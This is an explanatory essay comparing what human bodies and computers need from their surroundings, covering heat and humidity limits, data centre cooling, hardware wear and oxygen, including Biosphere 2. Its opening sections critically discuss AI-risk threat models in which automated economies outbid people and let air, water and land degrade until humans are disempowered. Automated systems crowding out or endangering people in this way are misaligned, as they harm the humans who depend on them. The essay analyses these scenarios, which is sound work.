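# The environmental conditions that machines and humans require

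## What is being compared

Human bodies and computers each work only within certain physical limits, and those limits differ. A person dies within minutes without oxygen, in roughly a week without water and in roughly a month without food, according to the round figures in a Lumen Learning textbook. Plants supply the oxygen and the base of the food. A computer needs electricity, a way to get rid of heat and, eventually, spare parts, but it doesn't use oxygen, water or food to run. This difference has mattered little in practice so far, because the people who build and run computers need food themselves. It would matter more if machines came to do most of the world's work. The questions then would be whether machines need the same planet that people need and, if not, whether anyone or anything in charge of them would still have a reason to keep the planet as people need it.

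Most of the writing on whether machines and humans need the same environmental conditions comes from people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and most of them conclude that they do not. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists what humans need from their surroundings to survive: oxygen, liquid water, the absence of poisons in air and drink, tolerable radiation, pressure and temperature, and complex digestible food. Its "human fragility argument" rests on the length of that list. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a story in which automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, and arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which the machines can do without, are depleted until people can no longer live. Salon's *Would artificial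 superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) extends the worry from humans to the whole biosphere and classes it as an environmental risk.

A shorter, popular version of the claim is that a world run by machines would end up cold, dry and lifeless, because machines need no oxygen, food or biodiversity and work best in cold, dry places free of anything corrosive.

That sentence combines several claims of very unequal strength, and a reader can accept the first without accepting the rest. A running computer plainly does not breathe or eat. How well cold, dry air suits it is a matter of degree that engineers can measure. The sentence then generalizes from the computer to all of industry, and from the air in one building to the Earth's air, and ends with a prediction that machines will get rid of what they do not need.

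### What a data centre is

The computers in this comparison are mostly in data centres. A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that holds thousands of computers and the power supplies, network links and cooling equipment they need. Each computer, or server, is typically a flat metal box that slides into a tall rack, and the racks stand in rows in a server hall. Fans or pumped liquid carry heat away from the chips, and a larger cooling system carries it out of the building.

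Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, because energy is conserved and almost none of it is stored or leaves in another form. A crane stores some of its energy in the load it lifts, but a chip switches tiny electrical charges on and off billions of times a second, and each switch warms the circuit slightly. Results leave the building as pulses of light in a glass fibre, which carry a negligible share of the energy. The fans' energy also becomes heat as friction slows the air they move. A data centre that draws 10 megawatts therefore gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, as much as five thousand two-kilowatt room heaters running continuously, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as it is produced. This is usually called waste heat, and most other machinery ends up producing it too, after more steps.

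### Five distinctions

The tolerance range of a body or device is the span of conditions within which it keeps working, and its preferred range is the narrower span in which it works best or lasts longest. A healthy adult, for example, can get through an afternoon at 35 °C but will work better at 22 °C. For a device, "preferred" means only that it breaks down less often, lasts longer or costs less to power.

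Wide tolerance, on its own, tends to reduce the reason to change the environment, although the popular claim treats it as a threat. If a server runs well enough at 15 °C and at 30 °C, its operator has little to gain from changing the weather. Remmelt Ellen blurs this point in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, an exposition of Forrest Landry's thesis of substrate-needs convergence, which holds that self-sustaining machinery will be selected to reshape the Earth to its own physical needs. Ellen writes that standardised hardware would be "robust over, and need, a much wider range of temperatures and pressures" than human bodies. But hardware that is robust over a range does not need any particular point in it. Ellen's meaning of "need" becomes clear only when he turns from running the hardware to making it.

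Making a machine and running it require different conditions. In Ellen's example, the raw material of a chip has to pass through a furnace at more than 1,400 °C, while the finished chip computes best in the cold, where its wires have less resistance. (Ellen gives the furnace figure for silicon dioxide, but it is the melting point of silicon. Silicon dioxide melts about 300 degrees higher, which doesn't affect the argument.) Human bodies need roughly room temperature from conception to death, because the same chemistry builds and runs them. What machines need therefore depends on whether they are being made or used. A finished laptop will run for years on a desk beside its owner, though no living thing could survive the furnace its silicon went through.

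Like the furnace, most places where machines work under harsh conditions are enclosed. An enclosure is a built space that keeps the conditions inside different from those outside. Critch and Krueger point out that machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, and that people can visit these places only with machines to keep them safe. This is true, but it compares an unprotected person with a protected machine. A Mars rover carries its electronics in an insulated, heated box, and the amplifiers along an undersea cable sit in pressure-proof housings. It is fairer to compare a bare chip with a bare body, and a rover with an astronaut. Machines still need less, since a rover's box doesn't have to supply air, water or meals. But enclosures weaken the popular claim. Where they are cheap to build, machines can have the conditions they run best in without anyone altering the planet.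 Enclosures could also let a limited number of people survive some alterations of the planet, at a cost.

An enclosure also limits how far the conditions inside it extend. Drying the air in a server hall doesn't change the rainfall outside, and steelworks hold metal at around 1,600 °C a mile from where people sleep. Anyone who argues that such buildings would change the atmosphere has to specify what would leave them (heat, exhaust, dirty water) and how much, or else how many buildings there would be and what they would displace. Ellen does offer an argument that connects the machines to their surroundings. He holds that the parts of a self-maintaining machine system would affect their surroundings in more ways than any control system could detect and correct, and that the effects that help the parts persist would build up. Whether he is right is a separate question from the melting point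 of silicon, which by itself is not evidence about the future climate.

Having no use for something is different from having a reason to destroy it. A car factory's owners have no use for the larks in the next field, but they have no reason to kill them either. The larks could still disappear if the company paves the field for parking, if the factory's runoff poisons the insects they eat, or if the field only suited them because a farmer mowed it and the farmer has sold up. In his 2021 story, Critch names the resources that run down but says little about how this happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two mechanisms, neither of which requires anyone to want people dead. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and an economy tuned to AI might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive.

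### Terms for the economy behind the machines

An ecosystem service is a benefit that living systems supply to an economy or to people, such as bees pollinating an orchard or a marsh soaking up a flood before it reaches a town. Nobody pays for many of these benefits, so they are easy to leave out of economic accounts. A substitute is a built replacement for an ecosystem service, such as a flood wall in place of the marsh.

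The production chain is every step needed to make, power, cool and repair machines, from the mine to the data centre. Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) lists the industries involved under the name "machine economy": mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. Hardware wears out, so a data centre without this chain has a limited life, like a person with a full larder but no farm. Over any long period, the whole chain should therefore be compared with the human body and its farms and waterworks. The chain is much more exposed to the outdoors than a server is, because it includes mines, rivers and power lines.

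An automated economy is one in which machines do nearly all the work, whether or not humans still own it or buy from it. This definition deliberately covers economies that would treat the countryside very differently. If people own the machines and spend the income on bread and seaside holidays, their spending still supports wheat fields and clean beaches. In Critch's 2021 story, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form what he calls a production web, in which they supply each other and can carry on with no input from outside. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who now funds work on AI risk, described a similar change on the podcast Manifold in 2026, in which the economy shifts towards serving AIs, and robots replace people wherever people have become the bottleneck.

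No self-sufficient machine economy exists yet. Tallinn says that AI cannot currently develop and maintain its own infrastructure, and that this is why people can still shut it down. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to Landry's thesis, limits the claim to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. So the measurements in this field concern present machines and factories, and every statement about an automated economy is an inference from them. The people drawing the inference are also a fairly small group. Krueger is an author of both *ARCHES* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Critch and Tallinn founded a healthcare company together, so their agreement should count for less than the same agreement among strangers.

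A decision-maker has an upkeep incentive if it gains from keeping an ecosystem service working or loses when the service fails. A brewery that draws its water from a spring has an upkeep incentive for the hillside above. A firm next door that stamps bottle tops may have none, even if its staff like the hillside. Critch's 2024 essay makes the strong assumption that environmental stewardship is an industry that serves humans and not machines. He places it in the "human economy", together with health care, agriculture, education and entertainment. If he is right, an economy without human customers would have no reason to look after ecosystems. But he does not argue for this classification, and some cases seem to count against it. For example, when loggers clear the forest above a hydroelectric dam, soil washes down and fills the reservoir, whether humans or machines use the electricity.

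### Why it matters who breathes the air

Until now, everyone who has governed has had a human body. A king could drink from a cleaner well than his subjects and live upwind of the tanneries, but he could not leave the atmosphere, so he had some reason to keep it breathable. That reason was never very strong. In the United States, officials and oil executives breathed the lead from leaded petrol along with everyone else for about fifty years before the country began to phase it out. Sharing the air protects people only from harms that rulers notice, believe in and cannot avoid privately. Still, it rules out the extreme case, in which rulers knowingly let the air become unbreathable and carry on unharmed.

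Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They cite states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. Even the worst regimes of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but that limit disappears if machines take over the work.

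A small group of humans who owned a fully automated economy would no longer need anyone else's labour, but they would still need breathable air, at least until they moved behind filters. They might also not care enough to keep the air breathable. Critch thinks that between 1 and 10 per cent of people would go along with an economy that was squeezing humans out, and would gain power by doing so until it replaced them too. This is a personal estimate, based partly on conversations with other AI developers. If machines did the governing as well as the work, those in control would need neither human labour nor breathable air. They would then have reason to keep the air breathable only if production used living systems, or if people had built suitable aims into the machines while they still could.

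## Heat, cold and humidity

People and computers both produce heat all the time and fail if they can't pass it on to something cooler. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts. NVIDIA's DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips, gives off about 14,300 watts from a box the size of a small fridge. The server has far more heat to lose, but its designers can choose how hot its parts run, which isn't possible with a human body.

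### How a body loses heat

The body keeps its core, which includes the brain and the organs in the chest and belly, close to 37 °C. *Heat, humidity and health impacts* gives the safe range as 36.8 ± 0.5 °C. Blood carries heat from the core to the skin, which has to be slightly cooler than the core for heat to flow that way. In cool air, the skin loses most of this heat by warming the air and by infrared radiation. These losses fall towards zero as the air approaches skin temperature, and in hotter air the surroundings heat the body. The body can then cool itself only by sweating, which works because sweat takes energy from the skin as it evaporates.

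Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone doesn't show how dangerous the heat is. Wet-bulb temperature accounts for both heat and humidity. It is the lowest reading on a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth, with air blown over it. Evaporation cools the cloth, just as it cools sweating skin. When the air can hold no more moisture, nothing evaporates and the wet-bulb temperature equals the air temperature. On a desert afternoon at 45 °C and 10 per cent relative humidity, it is only about 21 °C. A person can't cool below the wet-bulb temperature by sweating.

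*An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) turned this into a limit for survival. Skin normally stays at 35 °C or below, because it has to be cooler than the core. If the wet-bulb temperature rises above 35 °C, even soaking-wet skin in a strong wind can't lose heat if it is at 35 °C, so skin and core both warm up. By the time the skin reaches 37 or 38 °C, the core is at 42 or 43 °C, which is fatal. Sherwood and Huber allowed for people storing heat for a few hours and for cooling becoming very slow just below the limit. These corrections roughly cancelled out, so the limit stayed at about 35 °C, give or take a degree or two.

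This argument rests on thermodynamics, so it applies however fit or acclimatised a person is. But it assumes an idealised person who is naked, drenched, out of the sun, in a gale and doing no work. Sherwood and Huber acknowledge this and say that the limit probably overestimates what people could tolerate in practice. In the weather records they used, wet-bulb temperatures never went above 31 °C anywhere. They calculated that global warming of about 7 °C would push wet-bulb temperatures past 35 °C in small areas, and that warming of 11 to 12 °C would do so where most people now live.

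### What volunteers could tolerate

Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested this threshold on people at Pennsylvania State University. A companion paper, *Critical environmental limits for young, healthy adults (PSU HEAT Project)*, describes the sample as 12 men and 13 women aged 18 to 34. Each participant swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then sat in a climate chamber in a T-shirt and shorts and pedalled an exercise bicycle very gently, to imitate the effort of ordinary daily life. After half an hour, the researchers raised either the humidity or the temperature slightly every five minutes. Core temperature held steady at first, and the researchers recorded the conditions at which it began to rise steadily.

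In humid air, the participants' core temperature began to rise at similar wet-bulb temperatures, 30.3 °C when the air was at 36 °C, 31.0 °C at 38 °C and 30.5 °C at 40 °C. In the three trials with hotter, drier air, it began to rise between 25.8 and 27.8 °C. Nobody reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C before this happened. The main reason seems to be that the participants' skin was hotter than the 35 °C the theory assumes. It was above 35 °C in every trial by the time the core began to warm, and in the dry trials it was often hotter than the core. The participants sweated no faster in the dry trials than in the humid ones, so the hot air heated them faster than their sweat could cool them. Vecellio and colleagues conclude that no single wet-bulb temperature can serve as the human limit in every climate.

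These figures mark the start of trouble rather than the point of death. Vecellio told AFP, in a report RTÉ carried, that someone at the limit would take five to seven hours to reach a really dangerous core temperature. Sun and wind push the limit in opposite directions, and the chamber had no sun and very little wind. All the participants lived in central Pennsylvania, so people used to a hotter climate might do better.

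A ramp that rises every five minutes may also not reflect how people cope over a whole day. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 volunteers in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*. They first estimated the limit by the stepwise method, then brought the volunteers back for a day just above it, at 42 °C and 57 per cent humidity, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. Core temperatures kept rising. But those conditions are equivalent to a wet-bulb temperature of about 34 °C, much nearer to Sherwood and Huber's ceiling than to the Pennsylvania results, so the test doesn't establish what a day at 31 °C would do. In slightly milder conditions, the volunteers were on course for heat stroke within 35 hours, The Invading Sea (2025) reports. Meade added that such wet-bulb temperatures very rarely last more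 than a day. This is only partly reassuring, because Sherwood and Huber found that in extreme humid heat the wet-bulb temperature typically falls by only two or three degrees at night.

Computer models of the body give similar results. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, counted conditions as livable if a model person's core temperature stayed below roughly 38 °C for six hours. For someone barely active, the limit ranged from 34 °C at 95 per cent humidity to 50 °C at 5 per cent. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates survival limits at wet-bulb temperatures of 25.8 to 34.1 °C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7 °C for older ones. The low end of each range applies to very hot, dry air. Ordinary summer weather in much of the world also reaches a wet-bulb temperature of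 21.9 °C, but in the model this is a survival limit only when the air is that hot and dry.

People have a much wider margin in cold than in heat, because clothes can keep them warm. A coat traps still air against the body and slows the loss of heat, and a person can produce several times the resting 100 watts by walking or shivering. Without clothes the margin is small. Vecellio and colleagues give a standard formula for the heat that passes between skin and air. Assuming skin at 33 °C and a body surface of 1.8 square metres, the formula implies that a naked person at rest loses more heat than they make when the air is below about 26 °C. Everyone who lives through a northern winter therefore depends on clothing or shelter. In humid heat the body has to lose heat, and a coat hinders this. Above the wet-bulb limit, a person needs a cooled room or at least cold water, which requires power or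 a natural source of cold.

### Temperature and humidity ranges for servers

Most data centre operators follow the guidelines of ASHRAE, the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* sets out ASHRAE's two ranges, an "allowable" (tolerance) range and a "recommended" (preferred) range. The recommended range is 18 to 27 °C for all four main classes of equipment, but the allowable range differs by class. The figures for class A1 below come from TechTarget, and the rest come from Lenovo's *Ambient temperature/Humidity/Altitude*, a specification for one of its servers. The dew point is the temperature at which moisture starts to condense out of the air.

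| Class | Allowable air temperature | Relative humidity | Highest dew point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 15–32 °C | 8–80% | 17 °C |
| A2 | 10–35 °C | 20–80% | 21 °C |
| A3 | 5–40 °C | 8–85% | 24 °C |
| A4 | 5–45 °C | 8–90% | 24 °C |

Current AI hardware falls near the strict end of ASHRAE's classes. NVIDIA specifies the DGX B200 for 10 to 35 °C and 20 to 80 per cent relative humidity. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* gives the same ranges for a running GB300 rack, a cabinet of newer NVIDIA chips cooled directly by water. Lenovo's server can run in the wider classes, A3 and A4, only if it contains no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and no processor rated at 170 watts or more. ASHRAE also has a separate class for tightly packed hardware, H1, with a recommended range of only 18 to 22 °C.

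The reason is the amount of heat produced in a small space. Based on NVIDIA's figures for heat and airflow, air leaves a DGX B200 about 16 °C hotter than it enters. Air that enters at 35 °C leaves at about 51 °C, and the chips have to be hotter than the air that cools them. A low-powered server heats the air less, so it can take in warmer air.

Today's servers are therefore specified for roughly the air of a comfortable room. Air at 22 °C and 50 per cent humidity would suit both a person in a shirt and almost any server, which counts against the popular claim that computers need cold, dry air. But these specifications don't show that a computer has to be built for room air. Manufacturers choose them to suit their customers, who mostly keep servers in buildings where technicians also work. How much freedom designers have depends on what goes wrong outside the specified range.

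### How heat, moisture and cold damage hardware

Heat ages components. Inside a chip, current gradually pushes metal atoms along the wires, and the thin insulating layers break down. These changes happen when atoms get enough energy to move, and more of them have enough energy when the chip is hotter. Engineers usually estimate the effect with the Arrhenius formula, named after the Swedish chemist who used it for the speed of chemical reactions. Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters*, write it as:

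AF = exp[(Ea / k) × (1/Tb − 1/Te)]

AF, the acceleration factor, is how many times faster the part wears out at the higher temperature. Ea, the activation energy, is the energy needed to start the change that causes the failure. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. Tb and Te are the baseline and elevated temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

A common assumption for electronics is an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, which makes Ea/k about 8,120 kelvins. If a part warms from 60 to 70 °C (333.15 to 343.15 kelvins), the difference between the reciprocals of the two temperatures is 0.0000875. Multiplying this by Ea/k gives 0.71, and exp(0.71) is about 2.03. If 2 per cent of such parts fail each year at 60 °C, about 4 per cent should therefore fail at 70 °C. Similarly, every ten degrees of cooling should cut the wear by half or a little more.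 This is the best argument that machines do better in the cold.

Heat also wastes power. A transistor is a switch that leaks a small current even when it is off. The leakage grows as the chip warms, and the leaked current produces more heat. Fans speed up in response and use more power. Past a certain temperature, many servers slow their processors to protect them.

Moisture damages machines mostly through condensation. Water forms on surfaces colder than the air's dew point, where it can short a circuit or start corrosion. A running server usually stays dry because it is warmer than the air around it. Condensation is a risk on anything colder than the air, such as a chilled pipe or a server just brought in from a cold lorry. Fast temperature changes can also cause it, which is why Lenovo limits them to 20 °C an hour for the GB300 rack.

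Very dry air lets static charge build up on people and objects, and a spark can destroy a chip. For decades operators kept their halls fairly humid to prevent this. McFarlane (2019), in *Data Centers, Telecommunications Facilities Handbook Chapter Sees Another Round of Extensive Updates*, reports that research for ASHRAE found far lower humidity to be safe, which let ASHRAE widen its ranges. The "dry" half of the popular claim has therefore become somewhat truer over time, and the more tolerant classes of hardware can run at relative humidity as low as about 8 per cent.

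Cold does little harm to a chip, but it can damage the liquid cooling system. Lenovo allows a GB300 rack to be stored at −40 to 70 °C if its pipes are dry and filled with nitrogen. With purified water in the pipes, the minimum rises to 5 °C, because water expands as it freezes and can split a pipe or a cold plate (the metal block through which coolant passes over a chip). For a mixture of water and antifreeze, Lenovo's page gives the minimum as both 10 °C and 14 °F, which is −10 °C. The Celsius figure is probably missing a minus sign, since antifreeze lowers the freezing point of water.

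### Field data on heat and humidity

The Arrhenius formula predicts how a part ages in steady conditions. It is less clear how well it predicts failures in a data centre, where parts fail for many other reasons. *Temperature Management in Data Centers* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2012) studied about 73,000 hard disks in seven Google data centres between 2007 and 2009. Its measures included latent sector errors, in which a small area of a disk becomes unreadable. Models based on the Arrhenius formula predicted that failure rates would double with every 10 to 15 °C increase. These errors clearly increased with temperature in only five of the ten combinations of disk model and data centre, and below 50 °C the increase was linear rather than exponential. Swings in temperature had a more consistent effect than the average temperature did.

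The rule that failures double every ten degrees has a weaker basis than its wide use suggests. The blog Perspectives traces it to an American military handbook on the reliability of electronics, which is very old and did not deal with large data centres. El-Sayed and colleagues note that operators had often set their thermostats at 20 to 22 °C, and sometimes as low as 13 °C, on manufacturers' cautious advice. Raising the setting by one degree could save 2 to 5 per cent of the energy a data centre uses. A later article, *Temperature Management in Datacenters* (El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues, 2013), concluded that data centres had plenty of room to run warmer without losing reliability or performance.

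Manousakis and colleagues followed over a million disks, more than in the Google data, in nine Microsoft data centres for between 18 months and four years. They also had humidity readings, which the Google data lacked. Some of the buildings used chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water. Others were "free-cooled", meaning that fans blew filtered outside air past the servers. Relative humidity mattered much more than temperature, even inside the allowable range, and failures clustered when the air was humid. Most of the extra failures were in the disks' controllers and connectors, which are exposed to the air, and the researchers found many corroded ones when they inspected two of the sites. Earlier studies of temperature had disagreed, and one found a large effect on disks, so temperature can't be ruled out as a cause of failures. But Manousakis and colleagues think it matters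 less than humidity in data centres of this kind.

The cost calculations bear more directly on the popular claim. Cooling equipment for a free-cooled building cost about $0.70 per watt of capacity, compared with $2.50 for a building with chillers, and the free-cooled building used much less energy. The savings far outweighed the price of the extra broken disks, because software could keep copies of the data and carry on when a disk failed. An operator who is free to choose may well accept warmer, damper air and more failures if the cooling is cheap enough.

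All this evidence comes from spinning disks, most of them more than ten years old. An AI chip runs much hotter than a disk, carries far more current and costs far more to replace. The Arrhenius formula might fit it better, and the trade-off between cheap cooling and broken parts might be different.

### Do machines prefer the cold?

At a trade show in January 2026, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that the company's new Vera Rubin racks would accept cooling water at 45 °C. At that temperature, "the data center doesn't need a chiller," he said, according to Facilities Dive. Shares in companies that make cooling equipment fell. Huang added that the previous generation, Grace Blackwell, used water at the same temperature. According to Business Today, a mixture of water and antifreeze enters the Rubin system at 45 °C, flows through cold plates on the chips and leaves at about 55 °C,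 while the processors run at full performance.

Hot coolant has the advantage that it can lose heat even to hot air. Chien, a researcher on data centre efficiency, explained to Fortune (2026) that heat flows from hotter to colder, so hotter coolant is easier to cool outdoors. He gave the industry standard as 30 °C. If the outside air is at 38 °C, a dry cooler, which is a big radiator with fans, can cool coolant from 55 °C to 45 °C. It can't cool coolant to 30 °C, because the air is hotter than that. Reaching 30 °C requires either a chiller, which uses electricity to move heat from the coolant to the hotter air, or evaporating water, which can cool the coolant only as far as the wet-bulb temperature.

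Operators want a cheap way to get rid of heat. A cold climate provides one, so some operators build in cold places, and the popular claim is right to that extent. But engineers can get much the same result by letting the coolant run hotter, which makes the outside air temperature matter less. The human body can't adjust in this way, because its chemistry fixes the core at 37 °C and so keeps the skin near 35 °C. When the surroundings are hotter than the skin, the body has to shed heat by evaporation.

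Hot coolant has drawbacks. Lenovo's table for the GB300 rack lists a required flow of 59 litres of water a minute when the supply is at 25 °C and 177 litres at 45 °C, with eight times the pressure drop. Three times the flow against eight times the pressure takes 24 times the pumping power, but that is still less than 400 watts for a rack that draws more than 100 kilowatts. Wear may be the larger drawback. If coolant that is 20 degrees hotter raised a chip's temperature from 60 to 80 °C, the chip would wear four times as fast, according to the Arrhenius formula. The extra flow is there to keep the chips cooler than that, but "full performance" refers only to how fast they work, not how long they last.

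Huang's remark also prompted the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, to publish a note titled *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026). An executive at Compass, which builds data centres, told The Tech Capital, in *What does NVIDIA Rubin really mean for data centre cooling?*, that chips may tolerate higher temperatures in a laboratory but that a real building has to support a mixture of equipment. Bruno Berti of NTT Global Data Centers told Capacity that whether a site could run all year without evaporative backup would depend on the local climate. NVIDIA's own *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* limits its claim about running without chillers to "favorable climates", and the company's head of data centre cooling says that some places may need chillers for about 1 per cent of the year.

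Several of those involved, including NVIDIA, have a commercial interest, and the dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. Both sides accept that the newest chips can be cooled with water too hot for a comfortable bath, and neither argues that the chips need cold surroundings. They disagree about how many buildings can do without refrigeration altogether. The remaining demand for chillers comes from hot weather and from equipment built for cooler air.

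If the planet ever warmed by the 11 to 12 °C that Sherwood and Huber modelled, most of today's populated land would at times be deadly to an unprotected person. Coolant at 55 °C could still lose heat to the air in all but the most extreme conditions, so data centres could keep running in a climate that people could survive only indoors. The warming would still harm their operators, because every extra degree outside makes the heat harder to remove.

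### A humid 38 °C day and an Antarctic winter

At 38 °C in the shade and 60 per cent relative humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 31 °C. That is almost exactly where the core temperatures of Vecellio's young volunteers began to climb in air at 38 °C, so a fit 25-year-old moving about gently in the shade is at the edge of what the body can handle. Larry Kenney, one of Vecellio's co-authors, told the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment that the limit falls with age, so an older person is probably beyond the limit. An air-conditioned room protects both of them while the power stays on.

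The same air is also three degrees above the operating range of a bare DGX B200. The air's relative humidity of 60 per cent looks acceptable, but its dew point is about 29 °C, well above the 21 °C that Lenovo allows for class A2 and even the 24 °C for A4. The server might run for some time, perhaps at reduced speed, and would wear faster. If it got too hot, its operator could switch it off until the evening, whereas a person produces heat for as long as they live. Lenovo allows its own server to be kept at up to 60 °C while switched off.

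The weather would also cause problems for older cooling systems. At a wet-bulb temperature of 31 °C, even an evaporative cooling tower couldn't cool water to 30 °C, so a system that needed coolant at that temperature would require a chiller. Its pipes would be barely above the dew point, and water would condense on pipes at 25 °C. A system that used coolant at 45 °C would have neither problem.

At the South Pole in winter, −60 °C is normal. By the formula above, a naked person at rest there would at first lose roughly 1,400 watts, even in still air, and produce only about 100. To replace the lost heat while sitting still, they would need clothing with about ten times the insulation of a business suit, which is more than anyone can comfortably wear. Walking briskly, they would produce 300 watts and need only about three times the insulation of a suit. A person can therefore walk outside for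 a while in clothing alone, but needs a shelter to sleep.

The bare server also does badly at −60 °C, which is 70 degrees below its operating range and 20 degrees below the lowest temperature at which Lenovo allows its hardware to be stored in a box. If it did start, its fans would draw in air at −60 °C and blow it out at about −44 °C. Any water in its pipes would already have frozen. Some machines are built for the sort of cold the popular claim refers to, but a standard AI server isn't one of them.

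A small, well-insulated hut in Antarctica with 60 square metres of wall, roof and floor might lose about 1,400 watts when it is 20 °C inside. The server gives off ten times that, so its operator would have to let heat out. The operator could do this by mixing in a little outside air, much as free-cooled data centres recirculate some of their warm air in cold weather. But Antarctic air holds so little moisture that when it warms to 20 °C its relative humidity is well below 1 per cent, far under the 20 per cent that NVIDIA specifies, so the operator would have to add water or else cool the hut through its walls. The person's 100 watts would warm the same hut by only five or six degrees, so they would need a heater of about 1,300 watts to be comfortable. The person and heater together would use about a tenth of the power that the server does.

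## Oxygen, air pressure, pollutants and radiation

The South Pole is about 2,800 metres above sea level, so even in a heated hut, air pressure is roughly a third lower than at the coast and each breath brings in about a third less oxygen. The altitude is also above the limit specified for a current AI rack.

### How much oxygen people need

Oxygen partial pressure, the part of the total air pressure that is due to oxygen, is a better guide than the percentage of oxygen to whether a person can breathe the air. Oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood because its partial pressure is higher in the lungs, and less of it passes when the difference is smaller. Air is 21 per cent oxygen both at sea level and on the summit of Everest. At sea level the total pressure is 101.3 kilopascals (kPa), of which oxygen accounts for about 21 kPa. On the summit oxygen accounts for about 7 kPa, and someone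 who arrived straight from sea level would pass out within minutes.

The lungs also moisten the air, and the water vapour takes up some of the pressure. NASA's *Habitable Atmosphere* (2023) allows for this with a formula:

Inspired oxygen pressure = (total pressure − water vapour pressure) × fraction of oxygen

At body temperature the water vapour pressure is 6.3 kPa. At sea level, the inspired oxygen pressure is therefore (101.3 − 6.3) × 0.21, or about 20 kPa.

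Hypoxia occurs when the body's tissues get too little oxygen. The effects in the table below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Hazards of Nitrogen Asphyxiation* (2003). The inspired pressures are calculated for sea level using NASA's formula. The last column gives the altitude at which ordinary air has the same inspired pressure.

| Oxygen in the air | Effect | Inspired pressure | Matching altitude |
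|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9% | Normal | 20 kPa | Sea level |
| 16% | Faster pulse and breathing, impaired thinking | 15 kPa | 2,100 m |
| 14% | Abnormal fatigue, poor judgement and coordination | 13 kPa | 3,000 m |
| 12.5% | Very poor judgement, nausea, possible heart damage | 12 kPa | 3,800 m |
| Below 10% | Unable to move, unconscious, convulsions, death | Below 9.5 kPa | Above 5,300 m |

These descriptions fit a worker who walks into bad air better than someone who has lived in the mountains for years. La Rinconada, a gold-mining town in Peru, is at about 5,100 metres, where the inspired oxygen pressure is just under 10 kPa. The engineering blog exrocketman (2022) cites an article in *Science* on health in the Andes up to the same height. The National Academies describe how the body adapts to thin air by breathing faster and making more red blood cells. Even so, many people at such heights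 are chronically ill.

Safety limits for oxygen are much stricter than the limits of survival. American workplaces must have at least 19.5 per cent oxygen. NASA (2022) allows mild hypoxia for up to a week, down to an inspired oxygen pressure of 16.9 kPa. That pressure is normal in a town at about 1,250 metres, and it is lower in Denver. NASA has reason to be cautious, since night vision begins to suffer at around 1,000 metres and reaction time at about 2,700, and people often don't notice their own impairment.

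Too much oxygen can damage the lungs. It also makes fires easier to start and harder to put out, which endangers both server halls and the people in them.

### Biosphere 2

In September 1991, eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a glass-and-steel building in Arizona, for two years. The building covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm, a small rainforest, a savannah, a marsh, a desert and an ocean with a coral reef. Its founders wanted to learn how living systems work as a whole and whether people could live in such a building on Mars. Light, heat and electricity could pass through the walls, but very little air could. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) puts the leakage at less than 10 per cent of the air per year.

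*Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen and Nelson, 1999) reports that oxygen in Biosphere 2 fell from 20.9 to about 18 per cent in the first five months and then more slowly. After 16 months it was about 14 per cent. The altitude made this worse, because Biosphere 2 is at about 1,190 metres, where the total pressure is roughly 88 kPa. The inspired oxygen pressure was therefore (88 − 6.3) × 0.142, or 11.6 kPa, the same as in ordinary air at about 4,000 metres. At sea level, breathing 14 per cent oxygen would have been like living at 3,000 metres.

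The crew had headaches and little energy, and they slept badly. Rosen (2015) recounts in *Benchmarks* that the managers decided to add oxygen when the crew's doctor, Roy Walford, could no longer do simple arithmetic. Some of the fatigue may have come from hunger, because the farm produced less food than planned. But Mark Nelson, one of the crew, remembers feeling decades younger within minutes of entering a chamber that held 26 per cent oxygen, which is faster than a meal would have restored his energy. Trucks delivered enough oxygen to raise the level in the whole building to about 19.5 per cent, but it fell to about 18.3 per cent by the end of the two years.

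A fall from 20.9 to 14.4 per cent in a building of 200,000 cubic metres is a loss of about 15 tonnes of oxygen. The crew of eight would have breathed only about three tonnes of this in that time, even if plants replaced none of it. Most of the rest went to microbes in the farm soil, to which the builders had added a lot of compost and peat to help the crops. The microbes fed on the compost and peat, using oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally turn the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight, and both years were unusually cloudy.

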